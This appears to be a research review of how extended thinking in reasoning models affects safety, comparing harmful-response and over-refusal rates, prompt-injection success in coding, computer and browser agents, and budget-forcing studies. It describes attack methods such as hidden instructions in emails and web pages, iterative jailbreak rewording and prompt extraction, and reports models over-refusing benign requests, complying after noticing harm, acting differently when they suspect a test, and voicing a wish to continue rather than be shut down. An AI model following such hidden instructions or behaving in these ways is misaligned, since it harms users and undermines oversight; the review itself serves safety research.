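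Neither mechanism implies that thinking is bad for safety in general. When Lee and colleagues removed the thinking traces from the refusals in their training data but kept them for benign requests, the resulting Qwen3 models were less safe, and the 4B model's average reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%. The middle-sized models in SafeRBench may have recognised harm by thinking without starting to work on the task. The 0.6B model was perhaps too weak to recognise harm reliably.

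### Why the findings conflict

The way responses are judged can change which of two request sets looks harder for a model. Zhao and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Llama-70B refused 89% of StrongREJECT requests and 28% of WildJailbreak requests. Jiang and colleagues found the same model safe on 55% of StrongREJECT requests and 67% of WildJailbreak requests. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals, so a harmless reply that played along with a WildJailbreak scenario counted against the model. Jiang and colleagues looked for harmful content anywhere in the response, including the reasoning trace, so a StrongREJECT refusal counted against the model if it followed a dangerous trace. Differences in sampling may also have contributed.

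Automated judges also have error rates larger than many of the effects they are used to measure. Jiang and colleagues tested judges on 272 human-labelled responses and found that Llama-Guard was right 88% of the time, while matching refusal phrases was right only 70% of the time. Errors that are equally common with thinking on and off mostly cancel out when the two modes are compared, but thinking changes the wording and detail of answers, so it may also change how often judges make errors.

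The choice of requests matters as much. Ri and colleagues compared four open reasoning models only on harder sets of harmful requests. SafeRBench grades its requests by severity, not by how well they are disguised, whereas WildJailbreak consists of requests written to mislead. This difference may be why thinking helped middle-sized Qwen3 models in one study and harmed the 14B and 32B models in the other, though the two studies also used different judges. Nobody has checked by running both sets through the same models with one judge, which would be easy to do.

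The largest gap in the evidence is over-refusal, the refusal of benign requests. Mao, Latif, Gao, Jiang and their colleagues report harmful-response rates for different thinking modes, but these rates come from harmful requests alone, so they can't rule out that thinking makes models more likely to answer requests of any kind. For example, if thinking cut Qwen3-14B's over-refusal rate by more than 3.3 percentage points, the sum of its harmful-response and over-refusal rates would have fallen.

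Comparisons with original models do include benign requests, and they show distilled models refusing more of them. R1-Distill-Llama-70B fully or partly refused 5.2% of the safe requests in XSTest, compared with 3.2% for Llama 3.3, a difference of only five requests. Kini and colleagues found that refusals of simple questions about right and wrong rose from 0.5% in ordinary models to 32% in distilled ones. A general loss of caution can't explain the change, because the distilled models refused more harmless questions while also answering more harmful ones.

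## Extended thinking in deployed models: harmful requests, benign requests and hidden instructions

Some developers provide part of the missing evidence on over-refusal in system cards, the reports on a model's tests that they publish at its release. They test harmful and benign requests with thinking off and on. The newest such comparison is in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released to selected partners in April 2026. With thinking on, the model gave harmful answers to 2.65% of harmful requests, compared with 1.67% with thinking off, and its refusals of benign requests fell from 0.09% to 0.02%.

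### The newest comparison

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview and two older models on two sets of requests. The standard set covers seven languages, while the harder set is only in English. In the harder set, the purpose of the harmful requests is less explicit, and the benign requests come with elaborate justifications or an academic framing.

| Model | Test set | Harmful-response rate, thinking off | Thinking on | Over-refusal rate, thinking off | Thinking on |
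|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Standard | 1.67% | 2.65% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Mythos Preview | Harder | 0.72% | 0.99% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Standard | 1.48% | 1.46% | 0.48% | 0.35% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Harder | 0.86% | 0.60% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.85% | 0.58% |
| Opus 4.6 | Harder | 0.91% | 0.72% | 0.06% | 0.03% |

Mythos Preview's increase on the standard set is about four times the combined margin of error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Illegal drugs may account for much of it. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of the requests on that topic, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributes almost all of the difference between the two models' overall scores to it. Anthropic doesn't report results on the topic separately with and without thinking. If the set has about 16 topics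 of equal size, thinking would have to raise the failure rate on drugs by about 16 percentage points to explain the whole increase, for example from 18% to 34%. On the harder set, which has no drug requests, the increase was only 0.27 percentage points, slightly more than the margin of error.

Some of these failures may reflect a disagreement about policy. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still gives specific guidance on using illegal drugs when it judges that the user will take them anyway. A model could well decide to do this after thinking about the request, and some people who work in harm reduction would agree with it. The problem persisted in September, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

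The table may also understate the effect of thinking on Mythos Preview. Its thinking runs used the adaptive mode, so it may have skipped thinking on some requests. If it used thinking on only half of the harmful requests, and its answers to the rest were the same as with thinking off, the increase for that half would be about 2 points instead of 1.

The results also depend on what the set contains. In February, Anthropic found that thinking cut Opus 4.6's harmful-response rate on the standard set from 0.47% to 0.26%. Two months later, thinking made no difference to the same model's rate on that set. In between, Anthropic added the drug requests, expanded the tests on suicide and eating disorders, and reorganised those on child abuse. The benefit of thinking on the harder set was about the same both times.

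### Harder requests and plainer ones

The February card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the largest comparison, with 70,000 harmful and 70,000 benign requests in the harder set. Anthropic generated these requests with a model, whereas people wrote the 6,000 prompts in the standard set.

| Model | Test set | Harmful-response rate, thinking off | Thinking on | Over-refusal rate, thinking off | Thinking on |
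|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Harder | 0.89% | 0.75% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Opus 4.5 | Harder | 0.87% | 0.58% | 0.95% | 0.71% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Harder | 1.56% | 1.65% | 11.69% | 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5 | Harder | 0.95% | 1.81% | 7.15% | 4.87% |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.47% | 0.26% | 0.80% | 0.56% |
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 0.43% | 0.18% | 0.74% | 0.93% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 2.63% | 1.47% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
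| Haiku 4.5 | Standard | 1.55% | 1.05% | 0.33% | 0.20% |

On the standard set, thinking made all four models safer. On the harder set, the two Opus models gave harmful answers less often and refused fewer benign requests with thinking. Sonnet 4.5's rate of harmful answers stayed level, while its over-refusal rate more than halved. Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers almost twice as often but refused fewer benign requests.

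Haiku 4.5 may simply have become more willing to answer. Signal detection theory offers a way to check. It assumes that each request arouses some level of suspicion in the model, that these levels follow one bell curve for benign requests and a higher one for harmful requests, and that the model refuses above a threshold. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, but the distance between the two curves stays the same. In standard deviations, that distance is

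z(1 − harmful-response rate) + z(1 − over-refusal rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For Haiku 4.5 the distance is about 3.8 with thinking off or on, so its results fit a lower threshold with no improvement in telling requests apart. For Sonnet 4.5 it rises from 3.3 to 3.7, which is a real improvement, and all of it shows up as fewer wrongful refusals. The calculation assumes that the two curves have the same width and that every harmless reply to a harmful request is a refusal. Neither is exactly true.

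Thinking could still do more good than harm in Haiku 4.5. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and the harder set's rates applied, thinking would produce about nine more harmful answers and nearly 23,000 fewer wrongful refusals per million requests. A harmful answer would have to be about 2,600 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the extra harm to outweigh the benefit. For some weapons requests, it may well be that bad. But most benign requests don't come with the long preambles that tend to make Haiku 4.5 refuse, so the benefit would be much smaller in ordinary use.

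Anthropic attributes Sonnet 4.5's refusals to the same distrust that led it to turn away the medical student. Thinking may give the model time to notice that the underlying question is harmless. But looking for an innocent reading could mislead a model on the harmful half of the set, where Anthropic removed the most explicit signs of bad intent. For example, Anthropic reworded an open request for help recruiting teenagers into sex work as one about offering them housing and jobs, which makes an innocent reading easier to find. Many of the self-jailbreaks that Mao and colleagues found in open models relied on such readings.

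Anthropic disguised the harmful and benign requests in different ways, so the test can't show whether thinking helps a model see through a given disguise. The disguised harmful requests also aren't much harder than the standard ones. Averaged over both thinking modes, Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 0.82% of the disguised requests, compared with 0.89% of the standard requests in English.

Thinking lowered over-refusal more consistently than it lowered the harmful-response rate. The two cards contain 14 comparisons of thinking off and on, some of which repeat the same model on much the same requests. With thinking on, over-refusal fell in 13 comparisons and rose only for Opus 4.5 on the standard set. The harmful-response rate fell in nine, stayed the same in one and rose in four.

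A developer's other choices can affect a model's responses more than the thinking mode does. In June, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and then with the one it uses in its own chat product. With the prompt, the harmful-response rate fell from 2.54% to 1.21%, while over-refusal rose from 0.35% to 0.49%. The fall of 1.33 percentage points is larger than the change in any of the 14 thinking comparisons, the largest of which was Sonnet 4.5's fall of 1.16 points on the standard set.

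### The end of the split

Newer results on harmful and benign requests no longer include this comparison. Anthropic standardised its reporting in the June card. It now averages the results with and without thinking for models that can run either way, and reports only the thinking result for models that always think. It classed the Mythos and Fable models as always thinking, although it had run Mythos Preview with thinking disabled two months earlier.

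The June results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are harder to compare because Anthropic reports the first with thinking on and the second as an average over both modes. Mythos Preview's harmless response rate was 95.86%, 1.60 points below Opus 4.8's. In April, Mythos Preview's rate with thinking on was 0.49 points below its own average. If thinking had the same effect on the revised June requests, the difference in reporting accounts for nearly a third of the gap between the two models.

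Developers can't switch thinking off in Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so a comparison with thinking off no longer describes a choice they have, but they can still choose an effort level. In February, Anthropic compared effort levels on factual questions, scoring each model by its correct answers minus its incorrect ones. Extended thinking improved this score in models of every size, but also raising the effort level lowered it, because incorrect answers increased more than correct ones. The extra effort apparently made the model less likely to answer "I don't know". If it also makes models less likely to refuse requests, over-refusal would fall further and harmful answers could increase, but results on factual questions can't show whether it does.

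The June card instead describes individual cases in which Mythos 5 noticed a risk and complied anyway. One user asked for the warning signs of grooming, which a worried parent might need and an abuser might misuse. The model recognised the possible misuse, but Anthropic's reviewers found that this changed only the framing of its answer. It added warnings but gave more operational detail than Mythos Preview had. In another test, a user wanted voter outreach scripts that would appear to come from local residents. Mythos 5 acknowledged in its reasoning that this could be deceptive, then wrote the scripts. In both cases it behaved much like the open models that warned of a danger and then complied, though the cases don't show what it would have done without thinking.

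Thinking can also expose material that the answer leaves out. Anthropic shows users summaries of a model's reasoning, and in some tests, including a few on child safety, the summaries contained sensitive text that Mythos 5 had correctly withheld from its answer.

### Hidden instructions

A model that works as an agent, using tools on a user's behalf, also reads material from strangers. An email it has to summarise might contain hidden instructions to send out the company's internal messages. The user's request is innocent, so the model has to recognise that the instructions in the email didn't come from the user.

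Anthropic's June card still reports the two thinking modes separately for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 on this kind of attack. The first two rows of the table below come from that card, and the other three come from February's. Each figure is the share of attack attempts that succeeded without added safeguards.

| Model | Coding, thinking off | Thinking on | Computer use, thinking off | Thinking on | Browser use, thinking off | Thinking on |
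|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 17.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 45.3% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.49% | 0.29% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 35.4% | 28.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% | 18.3% | 19.0% | 41.8% | 16.2% | 20.5% |

The attacks and scenarios changed between February and June, so the rows are useful for comparing thinking modes but not for ranking all five models.

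In coding, thinking helped every model that the attackers managed to breach. The evidence is strongest for Opus 4.8, where at least one attack succeeded in 38 of 40 scenarios with thinking off and in 23 with it on. In browser use, thinking made Opus 4.8 clearly less safe, raising the number of scenarios with a breach from 60 to 81 out of 129. The other browser differences are small. For example, thinking reduced Opus 4.6's breached scenarios from 11 to 8 out of 389.

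Computer use, in which a model operates a graphical interface, is the hardest case to interpret because the test has only 14 scenarios. If attacks always succeeded on one scenario and always failed on the others, the overall attack success rate would be 7.1%, the same as Opus 4.8's rate with thinking on. Sonnet 4.5's rise from 19.0% to 41.8% is larger, but slightly more than three scenarios switching from complete safety to complete failure could produce it. The difference also disappears after 200 attempts per scenario, by which point attackers had breached 13 of the 14 with thinking on or off.

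Thinking could plausibly make a model either less or more likely to follow a hidden command. The model may identify the command as unrelated to the user's task, or it may treat the command as one more step and plan how to carry it out. The second outcome might be more likely with a web page full of instructions and buttons than with a code file, though these tests weren't designed to check this. Experiments that vary the thinking budget test the effect of thinking length more directly.

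Opus 4.6 also did worse with extended thinking on an outside benchmark run by Gray Swan, a security company. After 100 attempts, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time with extended thinking and 14.8% without it. Anthropic said that extended thinking had made such attacks less likely to succeed in earlier Claude models, and that none of its other tests showed the reversal. It couldn't look for the cause because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses, and it saw no evidence of a systematic decline in safety.

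That caution is reasonable, because the benchmark has only 19 scenarios, each worth 5.3 percentage points, and one or two could account for the whole difference. Anthropic is also right that Opus 4.6 did at least as well with thinking in its other tests. But if its remark about earlier models refers to hidden instructions in general, results in the same card contradict it. Thinking more than doubled the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 in computer use, and attacks on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in browser use succeeded slightly more often with thinking. The June result for Opus 4.8 in browser use is further evidence that the reversal isn't peculiar to one benchmark.

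Safeguards can change how much thinking affects a model's vulnerability to hidden instructions. Anthropic adds classifiers that look for these instructions and alert the model when they find one. Without safeguards, browser attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at nearly the same rate with and without thinking. With an earlier version of the safeguards, Anthropic found that 24.7% succeeded with thinking and 10.9% without it, perhaps because the model sometimes reasoned that it could ignore the alert. An updated version lowered the rates to 1.16% and 0.39%, so the choice of safeguards mattered far more than whether the model used thinking.

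### Very low rates and missing measurements

Many of these tests are now too easy to show much about whether thinking helps. Opus 4.6, for example, resists every coding attack both with and without extended thinking. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are independent, the true success rate in similar ones could still be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

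The sets of harmful and benign requests are so large that tiny differences look certain. On the harder benign set, Opus 4.6's over-refusal rate fell from 0.06% to 0.02%, or from about 42 refusals to 14 among 70,000 requests. Anthropic's margins of error are about as narrow as if all 70,000 requests were independent. But it made several versions of each request by changing the style, so errors probably cluster, which would make the true margins wider. Wider margins would hardly affect the comparison for Haiku 4.5, whose harmful answers increased by about 600, but they matter for the smallest differences between modes.

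Models may also behave differently because they notice they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during simulated conversations. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Those conversations were longer and more elaborate than a single harmful question, so the figure doesn't apply directly to such questions. But it raises the possibility that thinking sometimes improves a score by giving the model time to recognise the test, which a comparison of thinking off and on would count as a gain in safety.

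Other developers have published less on this. VentureBeat compared what three companies disclosed about hidden instructions for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. OpenAI gave benchmark scores but didn't separate them by setting, such as coding or browser use, or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described improvements over its earlier models but didn't give absolute rates by setting. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't let developers turn reasoning off, so outsiders can't compare its behavior with and without reasoning.

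The cards contain the least information about unclear requests, where thinking might matter most. Anthropic reviewed about 700 such exchanges for Opus 4.6 and described the patterns it saw, but didn't report error rates or compare thinking modes. Error rates would be hard to define. For example, when asked which groups would suffer the fastest and most severe symptoms from nerve-agent exposure in public places, Opus 4.5 answered as if the question were about emergency medicine, while Opus 4.6 refused because the question looked like planning for an attack. Anthropic calls Opus 4.6's response more cautious but acknowledges that the information is standard in emergency training.

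None of the comparisons includes the number of thinking tokens for each type of request, so they can't show whether a model thinks longer about the harder set than the standard one, or whether Haiku 4.5 thought longer before its harmful answers than before its refusals. Anthropic already returns a count of thinking tokens to developers with each response, so it could add average thinking lengths to its tables without running new tests.

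## Raising the thinking budget step by step

Several groups have raised the thinking budget in steps on the same requests, which shows more of the trend than comparing thinking on with thinking off. Safety rises most reliably when the model has a clear rule and the text contains everything needed to apply it. For plainly worded harmful requests, safety often stays flat as the budget grows, and it falls if harmful text in the thinking trace counts as a failure.

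### Clear rules and policies open to interpretation

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against adversarial attacks. They requested different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models then used. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

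Many of the tests used mathematics. The prompt instructed the model to ignore everything between two markers and solve a problem such as 74 + 98. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted hidden instructions. Anyone can check whether these attacks worked, and on the web-page test human graders agreed perfectly with the automated grader.

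Attackers generally did better with more text or more attempts. But when they filled the marked space with examples of the wrong behaviour, their success rate for any given amount of text fell towards zero as the model thought more. More thinking also stopped hidden instructions on the web page from working in most settings. Sometimes a little extra thinking helped the attacker at first. For example, when the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, models that did very little thinking rarely gave it, probably because they couldn't manage the extra step. The attacker's success rate rose with more thinking before falling towards zero.

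Misuse requests from StrongREJECT were the exception. Another language model reworded each request up to 25 times, learning from how its earlier attempts failed. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how much o1 thought.

Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading more than the models. The grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, but the model received only a reworded version. An attacker could leave out the malicious purpose and ask for general information relevant to the original request. For example, o1 refused to help with plagiarism, but when asked how people had plagiarised in the past, it described common forms such as copying without attribution. The grader counted this as a failure, although a plagiarism guide for students might include the same information.

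That explanation is convincing for the plagiarism answer, but Zaremba and colleagues support it with examples, so it's unclear how many of the successful attacks it covers. Where it applies, extra thinking can't be expected to help, because the request is unclear and its text doesn't reveal what the attacker originally wanted.

More thinking did help against a fixed set of attacks on the same kind of request. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and averaged the worst tenth of the answers to each request. This score improved almost steadily as the model thought more. So the exception is an attacker who can keep rewording a request until it falls into a gap in the policy, not misuse in general.

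They compare the model to a judge and the safety policy to the law. More time helps a judge make fewer mistakes in applying a clear law, but it doesn't settle what a vague law means. They say a safe response requires a policy to exist and the model to know it, tell instructions from other text, and apply the policy to unfamiliar cases. Their results concern only the last requirement.

Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview violate OpenAI's actual policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They didn't know which of five thinking levels the model was using. At each level they continued until they had 20 successful prompts, which Zaremba and colleagues then tried at the other four levels.

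| Thinking level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More thinking made successful attacks harder to find, but far from impossible. The bottom row probably exaggerates the benefit, because the lowest level was tested only on prompts that had worked against the model at higher levels, while the highest was tested only on prompts that had worked at lower levels. Even so, adjacent levels among the top three differ by only about one prompt in 80.

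Raising the thinking level made the model safer on average. Within every level except the lowest, however, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model used the most computation than on cases where it used a typical amount. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those cases.

Attackers can exploit the link between thinking and safety by trying to make the model think less. One such attack was effective on o1-mini but much less so on o1-preview. Developers can at least watch for it, because an unusually short reasoning trace is easy to detect.

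### Forced budgets in open models

OpenAI controlled how much its models thought through an internal setting that it described only loosely. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing, which cuts off or prolongs a model's thinking, to set budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

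The largest gains were against hidden instructions. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of them with a thinking budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt from users who tried to extract it also rose, from around 60% to 80%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to their prompts, which explicitly told the model not to follow any other instructions in the data. More thinking gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply this rule. If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over to a developer who relies on the model to work out which instructions to follow. *SecInfer* (2025) reports that existing ways of adding test-time computation, including sampling several answers, gave only limited protection against hidden instructions.

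On harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, refusal rates stayed nearly constant as the thinking budget grew. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of requests at every budget. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses and counted every non-refusal as a failure. This stability is consistent with the results of Latif and colleagues, who used requests partly from the same source and found a small difference between Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off.

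Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous, which limits what reasoning can achieve. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but a model may also have reached its decision within the first 100 tokens, since Ri and colleagues found that later thinking often has little influence on it. The average could also stay flat if longer thinking turned some refusals into harmful answers and some harmful answers into refusals.

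The flat line also starts at 100 tokens, and the largest changes may come below that. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes tests of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 with thinking limits from 1,024 tokens down to single digits. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell steadily as the limit shrank and was lowest with thinking off. On WildJailbreak, whose requests are better disguised, attack success stayed high down to about 32 tokens and then dropped sharply.

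These models were less safe with some thinking than with none. Yet when Jiang and colleagues forced R1 models to think well beyond their usual length, the models became safer than they were by default. An R1 model's safety may therefore be highest with no thinking, fall to its lowest somewhere near the model's usual thinking length, and partly recover beyond that. Testing this would require running the full range of thinking lengths on the same set of requests with the same judge.

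### When someone can read the trace

All of Wu and colleagues' results so far depend on judging only the final answer. But many open models show their thinking, so anything harmful in it reaches the user even if the answer is a refusal. Wu and colleagues argue that longer thinking makes this failure more likely, and they call the result an inverse scaling law.

Suppose each token has at least a probability p of leaking harmful content, given that nothing has leaked before it. The probability of at least one leak in a trace of L tokens is then at least

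1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is exactly 1 in 10,000, the probabilities are:

| Trace length | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10% |
| 8,000 tokens | 55% |
| 16,000 tokens | 80% |

The direction of the effect is guaranteed, because writing more can't remove something the user has already read. Its size depends on what we assume about p, and a constant p is unrealistic. A model that has decided to refuse is unlikely to write dangerous details later in its trace, while one that has begun planning an answer may write them in every other sentence. The risk is therefore likely to be concentrated in some requests instead of building up evenly across all requests.

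When Wu and colleagues judged only the traces, the share of R1-Qwen-14B's traces that passed the hidden-instruction test fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20–40%, less than the constant-risk example implies.

The hidden-instruction result may matter least, although it sounds the worst. A trace could fail even if the model ignored the instruction in its answer, and an attacker who wants the model to do something gains little if the model only considers doing it. Leaked secrets and instructions for making a weapon are different, because the attacker needs to see them only once, even in the trace.

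Hiding the trace removes most of this risk for an ordinary chatbot, but less of it for a model that can use tools while it thinks. A tool call takes effect immediately, so the model can't undo it by reconsidering. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could make calls from within their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with 8,000. The calls weren't real, and models trained to use tools might behave differently.

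Users can also sometimes extract a hidden trace. In a public competition run by Gray Swan, participants extracted reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Harm scattered across a long text

Extra thinking helps much more clearly when a model has to piece the harmful request together. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b at three effort levels on harmful requests they had split into fragments. The table gives the share of safe responses.

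| Effort | Fragments alone | Fragments in 64,000 tokens of text | Average across lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% | 27.0% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% | 64.6% |
| High | 92% | 63% | 80.4% |

The averages presumably cover more than the study's three main text lengths. At low effort, the safe response rates at two of those lengths were 72% and 12%, so the average over all three would be 28% even if the model gave no safe responses at the third.

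Raising effort from medium to high added almost nothing with the fragments alone, but it added 23 percentage points in the longest text. The harmful goal was the same in both cases, so the benefit of more thinking depended on how hard the harm was to find, not on how serious it was.

Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of GPT-oss-120b's reasoning. For the smaller GPT-oss-20b, that step improved safety less than going from low to medium did. With the fragments in 16,000 tokens of text, its share of safe responses rose from 7% at low effort to 60% at medium and 76% at high. Its reasoning traces averaged about 80, 490 and 970 tokens at those settings, assuming four characters per token. The share of safe responses therefore rose by about 13 percentage points per 100 extra tokens from low to medium, and by about 3 from medium to high.

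Most of the early improvement came from the model recognising the harm more often. At medium effort, GPT-oss-20b failed to recognise it in 22% of cases, down from 73% at low effort. But it still gave a warning and complied in 18% of cases, nearly as often as at low effort.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' safety, because an answer that only partly fulfilled the harmful goal counted as safe. In one example, GPT-oss-20b at medium effort explained how a software exploit works, with warnings about responsible use, and the answer was counted as safe. Some of the benefit of higher effort may therefore come from answers that became less complete but were still harmful.

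An extra instruction worked better than extra thinking. When Fu, Shahgir and colleagues added a system prompt asking the model to consider whether the combined information could cause harm, the results were:

| Model | Safe responses: usual prompt | With the instruction | Over-refusal: usual prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
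| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model, yet it improved the most and refused slightly fewer benign requests. It evidently could judge these requests but usually didn't. The instruction tells the model to make that judgement, much as the prompts in Wu and colleagues' tests told models to ignore other instructions. Over-refusal rose in the other two models, so part of their improvement may come from greater general caution. This could also explain part of the improvement from higher effort, but Fu, Shahgir and colleagues don't compare over-refusal across effort levels.

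### Whether robust models gain more

A more basic reason extra thinking can fail is that an attack has distorted what the model perceives. OpenAI's study included images slightly altered to make models misidentify them. A version of o1 that accepts images misidentified 46% of these with the least thinking and still misidentified 39% with the most.

In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). It holds that extra test-time computation helps more when the model's training data resemble the components of the attacked input. A model needs to understand an input reasonably well before it can reason about it or apply a rule to it, so models that are already fairly robust should gain the most.

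One of their examples shows the mechanism. Several image models described an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to name the subject from the descriptions alone. The least robust model described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high effort. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude answered "redshank", another bird, at low effort and "American coot" at high effort.

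In a larger test, McDonald and colleagues measured how many steps an automated attack needed to force a chosen wrong answer. They added computation by repeating an instruction on how to resolve conflicts between the image and the text. Against the most robust model, the attack needed 25 steps on average without the instruction and 63 when the prompt repeated it five times. Against the least robust, the average rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. When the alterations to the image were weaker, repeating the instruction also helped a moderately robust model, raising the number of steps from 19 to 27.

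Actual thinking gave a similar result. InternVL 3.5, an image model built on GPT-oss-20b, became only slightly more accurate on altered images when it used thousands of thinking tokens. After its image-processing part was trained to resist such alterations, the same extra thinking helped significantly.

The evidence from ordinary step-by-step answers is weaker. On 200 altered images, reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points in the least robust of three models, 9.5 in the middle one and 11 in the most robust. McDonald and colleagues count only the gains in the two more robust models as significant benefits, but the gains in the least robust and middle models differ by only six images.

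Some of McDonald and colleagues' own results also suggest that more robust models don't always gain more from thinking. Among several retrained versions of InternVL, those that were most accurate on altered images with almost no thinking tended to improve least when given more. They suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement. A model may therefore need some robustness to benefit from thinking, but gain little if it is already very robust.

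None of these tests involved harmful requests, so RICH can only suggest what might happen with refusals. Broken-up requests consist of ordinary sentences that a model can read easily. Thinking helped GPT-oss-120b most on the long texts where it started out least safe. The more damaging attacks in *Strong but Brittle* (2025) fit the hypothesis better. Two of them succeeded against GPT-oss models more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort.

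### Models trained to obey a length limit

Budget forcing cuts a model's thinking short or extends it past the point where the model would have stopped, and either may make the answer worse. Developers can instead train a model to plan its thinking around a requested length. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, started from L1, a family of models that already did this for mathematics. They continued the training on safety examples, adding an instruction to each prompt to think for a certain number of tokens, up to 4,000. The reward combined the safety of the answer with a penalty for missing the target length.

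They then gave versions with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters 60 jailbreak requests from StrongREJECT, at target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. Safety improved as the length increased, the opposite of what happened to the R1 models under short limits. Training probably explains the difference, because the L1 models had been rewarded for safe answers across the whole range of lengths, which would have encouraged them to use the extra tokens for safety.

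The result needs some caution because Llama-Guard-3 supplied the safety reward in training and also judged the final test. The models may have learned to satisfy that judge. Balaji and colleagues also report no over-refusal rates, so the longer traces could have led the models to refuse more requests of every kind, including benign ones.

Balaji and colleagues also tested whether a developer could save computation by storing the model's parameters less precisely. At 512 tokens, reducing them from 16 bits to 4 cut the share of safe answers from 40% to 10%, or from about 24 requests to 6. Reducing them to 8 bits lowered the share by only 3–7%, and the model ran faster, leaving time for more thinking. They argue that the extra thinking roughly makes up for the loss. But in their example for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit version was still slightly less safe after 19 seconds and 2,048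 tokens of thinking than the 16-bit version was after 15 seconds and 1,024 tokens.

### Effort levels and behaviour other than refusal

Changing the effort setting has mostly had small effects in tests of newer closed models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra on 19.4% of first attempts at low effort and 17.6% at high. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), a strong attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded 76% of the time at low effort and 68% at high, a difference of four requests out of 50.

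More effort can also make other kinds of behaviour slightly worse. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested o3 on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example into choices they didn't intend. The manipulation worked on o3 67.2% of the time at low effort and 70.2% at high effort.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's responses that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The model tended to dismiss the question when it did no reasoning, but often wrote about wanting to continue when it had a large budget. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed stable for most models. These are questionnaire answers, so they don't show that longer thinking would make a model resist being turned off.

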